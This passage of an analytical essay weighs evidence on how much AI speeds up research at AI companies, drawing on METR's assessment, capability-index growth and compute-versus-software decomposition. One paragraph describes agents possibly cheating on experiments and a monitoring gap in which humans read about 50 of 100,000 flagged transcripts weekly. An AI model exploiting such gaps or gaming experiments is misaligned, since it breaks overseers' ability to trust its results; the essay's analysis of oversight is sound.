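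The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

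METR guesses that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration is due to AI. If Anthropic's progress is running at twice its old rate, the other 20 percent of the increase would put it at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. The speedup from AI would then be 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The comparison period already included some help from AI, so the speedup over research with no AI at all is probably a little higher.

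Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from competitors, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's position is close to METR's. Its public risk report in August described a considerable speedup from AI, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a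 low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic may really be ahead of Google in using AI for research, but the two results may be closer than they look. Each company uses its own index, and METR's lowest alternative estimate is a speedup of 1.1 times, which would be hard to see in one year of scores. At 13 points a year, that speedup would add 1.3 points, and one unusually good model could add as much.

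METR's finding is also limited to "well-specified tasks." Benchmarks consist of such tasks, and these are the tasks on which agents can most easily improve results by trial and error. If AI speeds up gains on benchmarks more than gains in open-ended work, the index will overstate the speedup in useful ability.

### What a steady trend can hide

Drug approvals stayed at about 20 a year through decades of better laboratory tools and growing budgets. DeepMind's index has also risen at a steady rate through a few years of AI tools and growing investment, but its rise reflects a roughly constant percentage improvement rather than a constant number of discoveries. In this respect AI is more like computer chips, which kept improving at a steady rate while the number of researchers needed to sustain that rate multiplied.

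Time lags are also shorter in AI research. Nobody could have judged the screening robots after two years, but a change to an AI model can reach the public within months. There have been several rounds of improvement since October 2024, when AI wrote a quarter of Google's new code. That is enough time for a very large speedup to have appeared at DeepMind, but too little to rule out a small one.

Steady growth in the Epoch index could even hide a large speedup or slowdown in software progress, because the index combines gains from software with gains from more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that making training 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. If extra compute helps as much as extra efficiency, a hypothetical company gaining 13 points a year must be increasing the product of the two by a factor of 2.7 × 2.7 ≈ 7.3 each year. How much of that comes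 from software depends on how fast its compute is growing.

| Growth in training compute | Gain needed from software | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.8-fold | The starting rate |
| 2-fold | 3.6-fold | About twice the starting rate |
| 6-fold | 1.2-fold | About a third of the starting rate |

All three companies would report the same 13 points. At the second, software progress has doubled, perhaps because of AI, just as the supply of chips has tightened. At the third, research has become much less productive and the company has masked the decline by buying chips, which is roughly how the drug industry kept its number of approvals steady.

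Even if we knew how fast software had improved, changes in research budgets would make it hard to tell how much AI tools had helped. A company might have doubled its staff and experiments to keep software improving at a constant rate, which would have halved its output per dollar. AI tools could still have helped, because without them output per dollar might have fallen to a third of its original level.

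AI companies have most of the data needed to estimate how much automation has sped up their research. Each model's training compute would help separate gains due to hardware from gains due to software, and yearly spending on staff, experiments and running agents would show what the software gains cost. Estimating how fast research would have gone without AI also requires a comparison group, but the METR trial showed how reluctant people are to work without it. A company could instead run a trial that few people would refuse to join, giving some teams last year's AI system and others the newest one, and comparing how much each team improves a model over a few months.

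Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on such indicators, because companies' voluntary disclosures are incomplete and uneven. Pistillo and colleagues make a similar proposal and note that each company uses its own metrics.

### Partial and full automation

People who expect an intelligence explosion argue that these modest gains from partial automation are a poor guide to what full automation would bring. By Amdahl's law, a company that automates half the work can at most double its speed, while one that automates 99 percent could in principle go a hundred times faster. Pistillo and colleagues use the same reasoning to predict that companies will feel growing pressure to remove the last people from the process. They report that Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. Without the wait, the sessions would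 finish about five times as fast, though some of the waiting probably happens while people sleep, and busier agents need more chips.

Full automation would also change what drives growth. While people still do essential jobs, most additional AI labor sits idle until they finish. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does all the work, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

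Drug companies could not have made this reply, because trials in patients would still have taken years. In AI research, AI could take over many of the jobs that people still do, such as choosing directions and approving large training runs. In one recent Anthropic project that Pistillo and colleagues cite, agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction. AI companies expect to hand over the rest between 2027 and 2028.

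But some of those jobs are checks, and removing a check can make research faster but worse. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them, so they are unlikely to read one in which an agent cheats on an experiment. A company that stops reviewing results to save time trades reliability for speed, as a drug company does when it screens compounds on isolated protein because testing on living tissue is slow.

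The reply is also hard to test, since it is equally consistent with a speedup of 1.0 today and a speedup of 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, uses what he calls a naive extrapolation from METR's results to suggest that AI could be less than a year from fully improving itself. He notes that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. But one doubling at one company, with an uncertainty range from 1.3 to 3, is weak evidence for that conclusion.

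The theory predicts that the speedup will grow as AI takes over more of the work. AI leads 26 percent of R&D work at Anthropic, by the company's own count. If that share reached 75 percent and the agents did their part almost instantly, research could run up to four times as fast. If the index were still climbing at its old rate by then, with compute growing as fast as before, that would be strong evidence that scarce chips or weak tests were holding the research back.
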